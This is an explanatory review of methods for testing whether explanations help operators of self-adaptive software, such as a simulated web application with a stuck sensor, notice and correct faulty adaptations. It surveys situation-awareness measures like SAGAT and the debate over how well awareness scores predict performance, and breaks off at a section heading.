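# Measuring Whether Explanations Help Operators Catch and Correct Faulty Automated Adaptations

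## Supervising software that changes itself

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own configuration while it runs. For example, a shopping site might rent more servers when customers arrive and give them back at night. Each change is called an adaptation. Most adaptations need no human help, but some are wrong for the situation because of bad data, a bad model, a bad goal or a change that fails to take effect. A human operator therefore often watches the system to notice faulty adaptations and undo them.

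Designers have begun to attach explanations to adaptations in the hope that operators will supervise better. Researchers have mostly tested whether people like, trust or understand the explanations, rather than whether supervision improves. Pilots, plant operators and drivers have supervised automation for decades, and studies of them measure supervision more directly, with methods such as asking about the current situation, deliberately injecting failures and timing the operator's response.

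### Supervisory control

Engineers and psychologists use the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it act and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that the name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report summaries of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. In a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme emergency, while operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures themselves.

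Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Monitoring and small adjustments form a fast inner loop, while learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions, with diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. The extra step is useful for studying faults because an operator can notice that something is wrong without knowing what, or diagnose the problem correctly and then choose a poor remedy.

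Much of the trouble in supervisory control arises because the operator both sees the process and acts on it through the computer. Nobody can follow every event in a complex system, so the operator depends on summaries, which may draw on the same data that caused the automation to err.

### The adaptation loop

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard model of a self-adaptive system, a loop with four phases. The software monitors itself and its environment, analyses whether it needs to adapt, plans a change, and executes it. All four phases share a store of knowledge, such as models of the system and its goals. The model is usually called MAPE-K, after the initials of the four phases and "knowledge".

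Some systems use a handful of fixed rules for analysis and planning. Others use a policy learned by trial and error for both phases, as in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022). *POLARIS* (2025) uses agents built on language models.

A fault can enter anywhere in the loop. A broken sensor corrupts monitoring. A planner's model may treat a new server as available immediately when it takes a minute to start. Someone may have set the weight on cost too high, so that the software correctly optimizes for the wrong goal. A command to add a server may never reach its target machine. An explanation that the software generates from its own data and models will carry the same errors.

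### A web application with a stuck sensor

SWIM, a simulated web application, is a convenient running example. Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan built it because real web servers are costly to deploy and never reproduce the same conditions twice (*SWIM*). With the decision-making software built into the simulation, a laptop can simulate 18 hours of traffic on 60 servers, 29 million requests in all, in five minutes. SWIM can also run in real time, which a trial with human operators would need. Researchers still use it, as in *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026).

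The software can adjust two things: the number of servers and a "dimmer", a value between 0 and 1 that sets the proportion of responses carrying optional content. On a shopping site, product details are mandatory and recommendations of related products are optional, as *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (2020) describes for RUBiS, a similar application. Optional content earns money but takes computing power, so a dimmer at 1 brings in the most revenue per request and puts the most load on the servers.

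These adjustments trade three goals against each other: user satisfaction, revenue and running cost. Feit and colleagues combine them in one score,

$$R = 4R_{\text{satisfaction}} + 2R_{\text{revenue}} + R_{\text{cost}}$$

Satisfaction is 0.5 for average response times up to 0.02 seconds, falls linearly to −0.5 at one second, and declines slowly after that. Revenue over an interval of length $\tau$ is $\tau\lambda\,(dR_O + (1-d)R_M)$, where $\lambda$ is the request arrival rate, $d$ is the dimmer, and $R_O$ and $R_M$ are the revenue per request with and without optional content. The cost term is $-\tau c s$, for $s$ servers at a price of $c$ each.

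Feit and colleagues consider three responses to rising traffic reasonable. The software can add servers and pay for them, lower the dimmer and lose revenue, or do nothing and let users wait. An operator might prefer a different response from the one the software chose, but that alone does not make the adaptation faulty. A trial needs adaptations that are wrong under any sensible weighting of the goals.

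A stuck sensor can cause a faulty adaptation. Suppose ten servers share 60 requests a second, the dimmer is at 1, and the response-time sensor sticks at 0.1 seconds. Traffic then climbs to 90 requests a second. Because the sensor reading still indicates spare capacity, the software removes two servers, and the load on each remaining server nearly doubles, from 6 requests a second to just over 11. Users wait longer and longer. Beside each removal, the operator reads an explanation such as: "Response time is 0.1 seconds, well under the limit of 0.75. Optional content is already at maximum. Removing one server reduces cost."

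That account accurately describes how the software reached its decision, but it is false about the website. It is also close to how SWIM's sample controllers work. According to the documentation for *SWIM*, the first controller removes a server if response time is below the threshold, the dimmer is at its maximum and there is more than one server's worth of spare capacity. The second drops the condition on spare capacity, so once the dimmer is at its maximum, a falsely low response time is enough to make it remove a server. The first controller would probably stop removing servers as the remaining ones filled up, if its estimate of spare capacity did not come from the broken sensor.

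Operators can't detect the fault from the combined score either. With the reading stuck at 0.1 seconds, the satisfaction term is about 0.42. If users are really waiting 1.5 seconds, it should be about −0.53. The term has a weight of 4, so the total is nearly 3.8 points too high. The score climbs throughout the fault because the revenue term grows with the arriving requests and the cost term improves with every server removed. The evidence against the adaptation is elsewhere on the display, in the request rate and how busy the servers are.

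### What the operator can do

How much an operator can do depends on whether they are in the loop or on it. Cleland-Huang and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, who makes decisions at key points, from a human on the loop, who oversees a system that acts by itself. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the U.S. National Academies do not expect that people on the loop will step in before an error happens, though they may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves.

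Five kinds of action cover most of what an operator of SWIM might do.

| Action | What it involves | Effect while the sensor is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | The software waits for an answer before acting | A refusal keeps the server running |
| Veto | The software acts unless the operator objects within a time limit | Keeps the server, if the operator is quick enough |
| Override | The operator substitutes another setting, such as a lower dimmer | Relieves the servers at once, but the software may raise the dimmer again |
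| Roll back | The operator restores the previous configuration | The replacement server takes time to start, and the software may remove it again |
| Switch to manual | The operator suspends automatic adaptation | Stops the removals, and leaves the operator to manage the traffic |

A new server in SWIM typically needs 60 seconds to start, whereas a change to the dimmer works immediately, so a sensible operator would probably switch to manual control, lower the dimmer, and then add servers. Simply reversing the last server removal looks like a correction, but it may last only until the software next acts on the bad reading.

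Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite two fatal examples of this problem from aviation, the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, an automatic system wrongly registered the angle between the aircraft's nose and the airflow as too steep and pushed the nose down. The pilots noticed that something was wrong and struggled to raise the nose, but the system kept undoing their corrections.

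### Situation awareness, transparency and explanation

To correct a fault, an operator first needs an accurate picture of the situation. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness, and the National Academies report uses Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant facts, Level 2 is understanding what they mean, and Level 3 is projecting what comes next. For the stuck sensor, Level 1 is seeing that requests are rising while the reported response time has not changed. Level 2 is realising that these facts are inconsistent and that the sensor is probably faulty. Level 3 is foreseeing that the software will keep removing servers and that the site will become very slow.

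Transparency should help with this, but van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that the word has two nearly opposite senses. In the first, the operator doesn't notice the automation at all, which someone steering a remote robot may want. In the second, the only one that matters here, a supervisor can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

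One way to make automation transparent is to explain to the operator why it acted or recommends acting. The National Academies committee separates explanations, which usually look back at the reasons for a decision, from displays that show the automation's actions in real time. The committee believes that operators under time pressure will rely mainly on the real-time display, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental model (their working idea of how the system behaves) for later occasions. Where people have time to read and think, explanations can affect the decision directly. SWIM probably falls between these two cases, because an operator can read a sentence about a removed server in a minute, but not a full trace of the software's reasoning.

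*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) maps explanations to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Explaining the current state of the world supports Level 1, explaining the agent's decision-making supports Level 2, and helping the user predict the agent's behaviour supports Level 3. The paper then tests the resulting awareness with SAGAT, in which users answer factual questions while a simulation is interrupted and the display is blank. The scheme is useful, but its Level 2 explanations are about the agent. In the stuck-sensor case, an operator can fully understand the software and predict its next move, yet be wrong about the website. An explanation would help more if it also showed how far to trust the data. The National Academies committee lists sensor reliability and conflicting readings among the uncertainties that affect Level 1.

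### From noticing to correcting

To improve oversight, an explanation has to help the operator through four successive steps: noticing that an adaptation deserves attention, understanding what is wrong with it, deciding whether to intervene, and making a correction that works.

A weakness at any step can keep the operator from correcting a fault. The explanation of the server removal may help the operator notice the change but give a false diagnosis. Adding the age of the last sensor update might correct the diagnosis, but a hesitant operator could still wait too long for fear of interfering. After long periods of smooth running, the operator is also out of the loop and slow to detect a failure.

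Operators also have to decide when to leave a change alone. At three in the morning, when traffic is falling and the sensor works, the software is right to remove a server, but it displays exactly the same words as when the sensor is stuck. An operator who reversed every removal would catch the stuck sensor but also waste money every night.

### Trust and oversight

Trust is an attitude towards the automation, whereas overseeing it well means catching the faulty adaptations and letting the sound ones stand. The two are connected because, as Sheridan and Hennessy stress, operators act on how trustworthy the automation seems to them, however trustworthy it really is. An operator with too little trust spends time checking low-level functions and may end up preferring to do the work by hand. But more trust is not always better. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which relative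 novices might hand a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

People can trust an explanation for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. The National Academies committee, following a model by Lee and See, notes that people trust what makes them feel safe, what sounds competent in their field, and reasoning they can follow. The message about the removed server has all three qualities because it is calm, it uses the right vocabulary, and its conclusion follows from its premises. The committee also cites studies in which explanations raised trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they provided no meaningful new information.

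Measuring whether people understood an explanation comes closer to showing whether it helps them correct faults, but it is not enough. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023) proposes measuring comprehension separately from people's confidence in their understanding and their satisfaction with the explanation, in order to distinguish warranted trust from unwarranted trust. It defines comprehension as the gap between the information an explanation offers and the information a person takes from it. An operator could fully understand the stuck-sensor message and still leave the site with too few servers. The proposal does, however, count ignorance of an explanation's limitations as a failure of comprehension, and those limitations are what an operator of SWIM would most need to understand.

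Ratings of usefulness can similarly fail to show whether explanations help operators catch faults, which is one reason to record performance alongside them. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recorded both for software engineers. Suppose an operator sees twenty server removals in a shift, nineteen of them sound and one caused by the stuck sensor, each with an equally clear explanation. If the explanations persuade the operator to stop comparing response times with the request rate, the operator saves effort on the sound removals but misses the faulty one. At the end of the shift, the operator may sincerely rate the explanations as trustworthy, satisfying and useful. A colleague without explanations might rate the system poorly but keep checking the request rate and catch the fault.

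The National Academies committee cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which greater transparency raised trust and also helped people reject an agent's bad advice more accurately. But a high trust score alone doesn't show whether operators will catch faulty adaptations, so a trial has to include some and record what operators do about them.

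## Freeze-probe queries and other tests of situation awareness

An operator who lets a faulty adaptation stand may have missed the fault, or may have understood it and decided to wait. A record of the operator's actions looks the same in both cases, so researchers test the operator's knowledge during the task. They most often use a freeze probe, in which they pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask about the current situation.

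The standard freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed for fighter cockpits in the 1980s. Her chapter in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) is a practical guide to running it.

### Running SAGAT

The first step in any assessment of situation awareness is to analyze what operators need to know, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review of 17 measures by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues. Well before the trial, researchers interview experts, break the job down into goals and decisions, and list the information each decision requires. In SWIM, one goal is to keep response times acceptable. One decision under that goal is whether to override a server removal, which requires information such as the request rate, the number of active servers and whether the response-time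 reading is believable.

The researchers then turn the list into queries at the three levels of awareness. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) wrote 91 queries for a simulated flight deck where people pump fuel between tanks. At Level 1, participants might have to say whether a certain pump is on. At Level 2, they might have to say whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. At Level 3, they might have to predict whether the fuel will fall below the tank's limit in the next 30 seconds.

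Participants practise first, and three to five freezes are usually enough to get used to the procedure. In the trial, freezes come at random times, because participants in earlier studies worked out the pattern when freezes coincided with particular events. Endsley's rule of thumb is no freezes in the first three to five minutes, while participants are still building a picture of the situation, and at least a minute between freezes.

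When the simulation stops, the screens go blank and participants answer queries without talking to each other. There is seldom time for every query, so a computer selects some at random. Endsley encourages guessing, since experienced operators also rely on sensible assumptions in real work. The simulation resumes after a fixed time, whether or not participants have finished.

### A query set for SWIM

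Suppose the freeze comes just after the software, acting on the stuck sensor's reading, has removed a second server. Eight servers are handling 90 requests a second and the dimmer is at 1. Users are waiting 1.5 seconds, but the sensor still reads 0.1. A small query set might look like this.

| Query | What it tests | Correct answer | Likely answer from an operator who trusts the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
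| How many servers are active? | Level 1 | 8 | 8 |
| How many requests arrive each second? | Level 1 | 90 (accept 81 to 99) | 90 |
| Which goals is the site sacrificing now: user satisfaction, revenue, running cost or none? | Level 2 | User satisfaction | None |
| If load keeps rising, what will the software do next: add a server, remove one, lower the dimmer or nothing? | Level 3 | Remove a server | Add a server |
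| Which reading did the last adaptation rely on? | The automation's own state | Response time | Response time |

The correct answers have to come from the simulator's record of what happened. If researchers took them from the data the software uses, the operator who trusted the broken sensor would get full marks. They could avoid this by inserting the fault between the simulator and the software, so that the simulator's log keeps the true response time.

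To score answers to the Level 2 query, the researchers need to set a rule in advance. They might count satisfaction as sacrificed when the true response time exceeds 0.75 seconds, revenue when the dimmer is below 1, and cost when the site has more servers than its traffic requires. Where no rule is adequate, Endsley lets an expert with access to all the information supply the answer. For the Level 3 query, the researchers could replay the session and let it continue past the freeze. At full speed, *SWIM* would run an hour's session in about 17 seconds.

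The correct prediction for the SWIM controller that ignores spare capacity is "remove a server". An operator who understands the fault would give that answer, but so would one who has only noticed that the last two adaptations were removals. The Level 2 answer helps to distinguish these operators. The last query is weak for a different reason, because an operator who has just read the explanation can answer from the explanation's wording alone.

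### Scoring the answers

Endsley recommends marking each answer right if it falls within a tolerance band and wrong otherwise. A pilot's estimate of groundspeed, for example, might count as right if it is within 10 miles an hour of the true speed. A query that the participant saw but didn't answer counts as wrong, while a query that the computer didn't select isn't scored. Researchers then compare the percentage of right answers between conditions, using statistical tests suited to right-or-wrong data.

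In Endsley's experience, 30 to 60 answers per query in each condition are adequate when the same people work in all the conditions. She has stopped the simulation three times in a 15-minute run without ill effects. With three freezes per run, ten operators who each completed one run per condition and answered the whole SWIM set at every freeze would produce 30 answers per query in each condition. If the computer drew only half the queries at each freeze, the trial would need twice as many runs to produce the same number of answers per query.

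When questions are drawn at random, some participants get harder ones than others. Smith and colleagues corrected for this by reducing the score on each question by the proportion of all participants who answered it correctly. A right answer earned 0.1 points if 90% of participants got the question right, and 0.6 points if 40% did.

Whether to add the answers up into one score is a harder choice. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, an early critical review for the U.S. Air Force, approaches it through reliability, defined as

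$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

where $T$ is the true score and $e$ is random measurement error. Summing many correlated answers raises reliability. Subtracting one score from another tends to lower it, because the subtraction cancels what the two scores have in common and leaves mostly error. Fracker therefore advises using sums where possible and avoiding comparisons of a person's strengths and weaknesses.

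In a trial of explanations, a single score can hide important differences between queries. Suppose operators with explanations get 90% of the queries about the software right and 50% of those about the website, while operators without them get 60% and 80%. Both groups average 70%, even though the explanations drew attention away from the website. It therefore seems better to analyse the queries separately and collect enough answers to each one to keep the error down.

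### Questions with the displays visible

An operator gets no credit in SAGAT for knowing exactly where to find a number they don't remember. Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation-Present Assessment Method (SPAM) to count that knowledge as awareness. The displays stay visible while the operator answers, and the main measure is how long the answer takes.

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried SPAM with 12 air traffic control instructors. When the controller answered a ringing telephone, an experimenter read out a question and started a timer. The questions included which of two aircraft had the lower altitude and whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. The same controllers also worked through a SAGAT scenario, but with only one question per freeze, at moments chosen with an expert's help. This differs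 quite a bit from the procedure Endsley recommends, so the study isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

With SWIM, a caller might ask whether the site is keeping up with demand. An operator who has been comparing the readings can answer at once, while one who hasn't will need time to look. But an operator who trusts the stuck sensor will give a wrong answer just as quickly, so researchers would have to record accuracy as well as response time.

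Other real-time probes work much like SPAM, but operators usually can't put off the question. Sometimes an actor asks it as part of the scenario, for example while playing a colleague who wants to know how many servers are running. Endsley objects to the delay SPAM allows because operators can wait for a quiet moment, so researchers learn little about the busy ones.

### Asking operators to rate themselves

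Self-ratings are much cheaper, since they need no task analysis and no correct answers. The most common is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. Participants rate their understanding of the situation ($U$), the demands on their attention ($D$) and the attention they had available ($S$), and the researchers calculate

$$\text{SART} = U - D + S$$

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, used both SART and SAGAT with 38 air force participants in a flight simulator. Before any training, one group's average SART score was 24.55, which is understanding (14.35) minus demand on attention (9.15) plus supply of attention (19.35). Attention supply adds more to this score than understanding does, so people can score well by feeling alert and unhurried, as an operator may when reading calm messages from a system with a stuck sensor.

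Zhou and colleagues then gave this group two weeks of memory training. Its SAGAT scores rose far more than the control group's (p < 0.001). SART totals didn't differ reliably (p = 0.143), although ratings of understanding did (p = 0.046). In other studies, SART scores mostly don't correlate with SAGAT or SPAM scores, and they tend to rise with people's confidence.

Confidence is still worth recording, as long as researchers don't mistake it for knowledge. For example, the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness combines factual queries with a rating of how sure the person is of each answer. In a trial with SWIM, this could identify operators who are confident but wrong, who are the least likely to check.

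### Measures from nuclear control rooms

A control-room operator has to follow many slowly changing quantities, and their direction of change often matters more than their exact values. In the Garland and Endsley volume, Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe a version of SAGAT for this work, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI). It has 105 questions, one for each of 35 plant measurements in each of three time frames. For example, operators say how the water level in a pressure vessel has changed in the recent past, how it compares with normal, and how they expect it to change over the next few minutes. At each freeze, they turn away from the displays and answer 12 questions that a computer draws from the set.

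The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favour one answer. Reporting a real change is a hit, and reporting a change that didn't happen is a false alarm. From the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$, researchers calculate a sensitivity score, usually as

$$A' = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{F}{H} + \frac{1-H}{1-F}\right)$$

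when $H$ is at least as large as $F$. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator who reports 80% of the real changes and 30% false ones scores about 0.83. Someone who says "changing" nine times out of ten regardless of the truth has a hit rate of 90% but scores only 0.5. Percentages of correct answers can't make this correction, because they depend on how many of the measurements happened to be changing.

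Collier and Follesø found that scores dropped after a disturbance in the plant, and that a licensed crew did better than unlicensed test subjects. They also stopped a text list of alarms from updating for part of the run, while a graphical overview stayed live. When the list started updating again, the average score of the three most competent participants unexpectedly fell from 0.81 to 0.62. The researchers suggest that two live displays may have given these participants too much to take in. Three people are far too few to settle this, but the result is a reason to test whether adding explanations to a busy display might also reduce awareness.

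Questions about trends also cover only part of the operator's job. Later nuclear measures include the Process Overview Measure, which tests how well operators monitor a plant. In another, crews answer questions about the state of safety functions and major systems such as the emergency power supply. A similar question for SWIM would be whether the site could cope if one more server failed.

### Predicting awareness from physiological signals

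Measuring situation awareness without questions would avoid interrupting participants. Smith and colleagues tried to predict SAGAT-style scores from six kinds of sensor data, including brain activity, eye movements and heart rate. Each of their 31 participants flew a simulation for 24 minutes, with 12 freezes and 18 yes-or-no questions per freeze.

The researchers judged their models by $Q^2$, the share of the variation in unseen scores that a model predicts. A perfect model has a $Q^2$ of 1, and one no better than guessing the average has 0. The main models reached 0.14 for Level 1, 0.00 for Level 2, 0.26 for Level 3 and 0.36 for the total score. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised the $Q^2$ for the total score to 0.41, and a version using only brain activity and eye movements reached 0.48. All the main models beat 50 versions trained on shuffled scores, so the signals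 carry some information about awareness.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would predict a new operator's scores. Every participant contributed data to both the training and test sets, so the models were never tested on someone new. Each score was also an average over three freezes, so neighbouring scores shared some of the same answers. Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening in real time. Even a better model would need data from freeze probes for training.

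### How often the measures find a difference

Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies compared the question-based methods by sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference that the researchers had reason to expect. SAGAT scored 94%, real-time probes 73% and SPAM 64%.

The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the run, an adequate sample and analysis by level or by query. Across all 152 SAGAT studies the figure was 85.5%, which is safer to compare with the figures for other methods. Endsley, who made the comparison, also invented SAGAT. Sensitivity here doesn't account for false alarms, so a method that found a difference every time, real or not, would score 100%.

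A more recent meta-review, with searches up to February 2025, covered 14 systematic reviews and 38 measurement tools. It also recommends SAGAT as current best practice, but much of the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews. There is little evidence on its reliability. In one study of nursing students, a common index of how well the answers to different queries agree ranged from 0.37 to 0.72; researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low agreement is not necessarily a flaw in SAGAT, since someone can know the number of servers without knowing what the software will do next.

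### Does SAGAT mostly measure memory?

Operators answer SAGAT queries with the screens blank, so a poor score might reflect poor memory rather than poor awareness. Durso and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers are sometimes surprisingly bad at recalling information that is normally in front of them. A controller can do the job well without memorising call signs.

Endsley replies that people could still answer five or six minutes into a freeze without their memories fading. Her 2021 review also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold and use information over short periods. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues, however, suggests that there is a link. Their participants practised for 40 minutes, six times a week, on a task in which they had to spot when a number or the position of a square matched one from several steps earlier.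 The practice raised their SAGAT scores even though the task was unrelated to flying.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training improved awareness. It may instead have made the instruments easier to remember during a freeze. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the displays were always out of sight when participants answered. Gonzalez and Wimisberg's design in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making* is better suited to the question, because they compared queries answered with the display covered and uncovered and accounted for people's working memory.

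The choice of queries can reduce the problem. Experimenters can fairly ask a SWIM operator whether traffic has been rising and whether the servers can cope, because an operator who has to look that up has probably not been thinking about it. Expecting the operator to remember a request rate of 90 would be unfair, because the number is always on the screen.

### Interruption and cueing

Salmon and colleagues report the common criticism that freezes intrude on the task. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions in total. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In another third, they expected a freeze but none occurred, and in the rest, they expected one and it occurred. Neither enemy aircraft shot down nor the pilots' own losses differed significantly between the three conditions.

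That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a study of six people could easily miss a moderate effect. The analysis also appears to treat the 90 missions as independent, although each pilot flew 15 of them. Endsley's later review adds some support, since none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or workload, whereas 6 of 15 found such harm from SPAM. But the pilots were busy throughout their missions, while someone supervising SWIM may have nothing to do for half an hour and could become more alert after a freeze.

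Queries can also direct attention to things the operator would otherwise have ignored. Endsley warns that participants who know which topics to expect may appear more aware only because they have shifted their attention from other things. She recommends drawing the queries at random from the whole set of requirements. In a SWIM trial, a question about whether the response-time sensor is working would reveal the fault if it appeared only when the sensor was stuck. The researchers would also need to ask it during sound adaptations, along with similar questions about other readings.

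Random selection does not fully solve the problem, because a pause also gives people time to think. Fracker distinguishes momentary awareness, formed under the pressure of events, from reflective awareness, which people can reach at leisure. During a two-minute freeze, an operator who has just written down "eight servers" and "90 requests" may only then realise that a response time of 0.1 seconds makes no sense. The risk is probably greater with SPAM, since the operator can check the display immediately.

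### When the questions are the treatment

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) of Delft University of Technology used this side effect by asking awareness questions to keep people mentally engaged while they supervised a fully automated air traffic control system. Every 100 seconds a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen, and the participant had 30 seconds to answer. Some runs used Level 1 and 2 questions, such as whether a certain aircraft was of the heavy type. Others used Level 2 and 3 questions, such as whether one aircraft would need to overtake another to avoid a further conflict.

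After 7 or 29 minutes the automation failed, an alarm sounded and the participant had to take over. Workload jumped in every condition, but at the first rating after the failure it was significantly lower for people who had been answering the higher-level questions. The benefit was clearest after the 29-minute wait. The questions did not significantly affect how well people then controlled the traffic.

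The experiment had only eight participants, all staff or students rather than professional controllers. It had no condition without questions, so it shows that the type of question matters but not whether questions are better than none. Because an alarm announced the failure, the experiment can't show whether the questions would have helped anyone notice it. Kim and colleagues think the tool may be more useful in training than in daily operation, where it would be distracting.

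Even so, the result is a problem for any study that questions operators while testing explanations. If regular questions prompt everyone to compare the request rate with the response time, operators without explanations may catch the stuck sensor as often as those with them, and the study would miss a real benefit. It would also miss a real harm if explanations made operators complacent and the questions made them attentive again. Endsley suggests that cautious researchers run half their trials without freezes. With SWIM, researchers would use those runs to measure how many operators catch the fault.

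## How well awareness scores predict performance

Across published studies, people with higher awareness scores perform better on average, but the relationship is modest, varies greatly between studies, and does not show that raising awareness would improve performance. Researchers often judge a display or a training course by awareness scores alone, assuming that operators who know more will also perform better. The relationship is not reliable enough to justify this, so a trial with SWIM that questions operators during freezes also needs to count how many of them catch the stuck sensor.

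### Endsley's case for a strong link

Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies found that awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used objective measures, with a mean correlation of 0.46, according to a summary by Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) in *Human factors and ergonomics*. A correlation ($r$) of 1 means that performance rises with awareness in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that the two have no straight-line relationship. The mean correlation was 0.46 for SAGAT, which hides the displays, and 0.41 for SPAM, which leaves them visible.

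Endsley counted a study as predictive if any of its awareness measures predicted any performance measure, reasoning that not all awareness is relevant to every task and that most studies record only a few kinds of performance. This is sensible up to a point. An operator of SWIM who knows how many servers are running won't necessarily be quicker to lower the dimmer, so a correlation of zero between the two would be weak evidence about awareness in general.

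Endsley scored a study 1 if at least one positive correlation was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. A study scored 0.5 if its best result was marginal, with a threshold of 10%, and 0 otherwise. Endsley included only significant and marginal results in each study's average correlation.

### What the filter does to the average

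Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, argue that this procedure largely guarantees the conclusion it reaches. They re-examined the 46 papers behind Endsley's figures on prediction and could use 38, which reported 241 correlations between awareness and performance. Only 117 were significant in the expected direction. Endsley's averages come to 0.46 overall, but the mean of all 241 correlations was 0.29.

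The filter raises the average because a small study can reach significance only with a large correlation. For $N$ participants, the smallest correlation that passes is

$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + N - 2}}$$

where $t$ is the cut-off for the chosen level of significance. The median sample in these papers was 24 people, which makes the smallest significant correlation 0.34 and the smallest marginal one 0.27. If the true correlation were only 0.1, the results that passed from studies of this size would still average more than 0.27.

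The 89% figure has a related weakness. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study with 24 participants has only a 41% chance of finding a single significant effect. But the typical paper reported three correlations for each awareness measure, and needed only one significant result for full marks. The chance of getting at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^3 \approx 0.79$$

This calculation assumes that the three tests are independent. Tests on the same participants usually aren't, so the real chance is probably somewhat lower. Still, if the relationship is medium-sized and each study tests for it several times, we would expect a high proportion of "predictive" studies. Even with no relationship, three independent tests would produce at least one significant positive result 14% of the time.

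The corrected figure of 0.29 may still be too high. Bakdash and colleagues found 139 further results, in 14 papers, that researchers had evidently tested but left out or described only as non-significant. In ten of the 38 papers, researchers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One team had 10 participants but calculated significance as though it had 54.

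### Counting every effect

The 2020 critique reused Endsley's selection of papers, so its results do not cover the wider literature. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed ten awareness measures in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, using 678 effects from 77 papers. The mean correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, and they estimate that individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60.

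Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For 0.26 this is about 7%, so 93% of the variation in performance is unrelated to the awareness score. Another way to picture it is to choose two operators at random and bet that the one with the higher awareness score will also perform better. If both scores follow a bell curve, the bet succeeds with probability

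$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

which is 58% for a correlation of 0.26. With Endsley's 0.46 it would be 65%. The dispute over the average therefore matters less for a trial of explanations than it might seem, since neither figure would justify using awareness scores in place of a record of who caught the fault.

The range matters more, because researchers planning a trial with SWIM can't know beforehand where in it the value for their queries and faults will fall. At 0.60, awareness scores would be a fairly good guide to performance, while at −0.15 the more aware operators would do slightly worse.

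Some of the weakness probably comes from noisy measurement. Random error in either score pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_P}$$

where $A$ is awareness and $P$ is performance. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.52 would appear as 0.26. This fits a suggestion by de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, that the correlation might approach 0.50 in ideal conditions, such as an experiment with many repeated trials. A trial with one stuck sensor per operator is far from ideal in this respect. Each person's record consists of a single catch or miss, which may depend on where they happened to be looking.

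A linear correlation can also understate a relationship that levels off. In simulated air combat, combat-ready F/A-18 pilots did better in some respects when their team's awareness was more accurate, but the gains shrank as accuracy increased. A similar pattern is likely with SWIM, because remembering the exact request rate adds little once an operator understands that the sensor is stuck.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent synthesis, is a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024. It found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. A correlation of about 0.3 is conventionally considered medium and 0.5 large, so this result seems closer to Bakdash's than to Endsley's. The comparison is loose because the 265 effect sizes also cover seven factors that might influence awareness. Of these, the type of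 task had the strongest association with awareness.

### Endsley's reply

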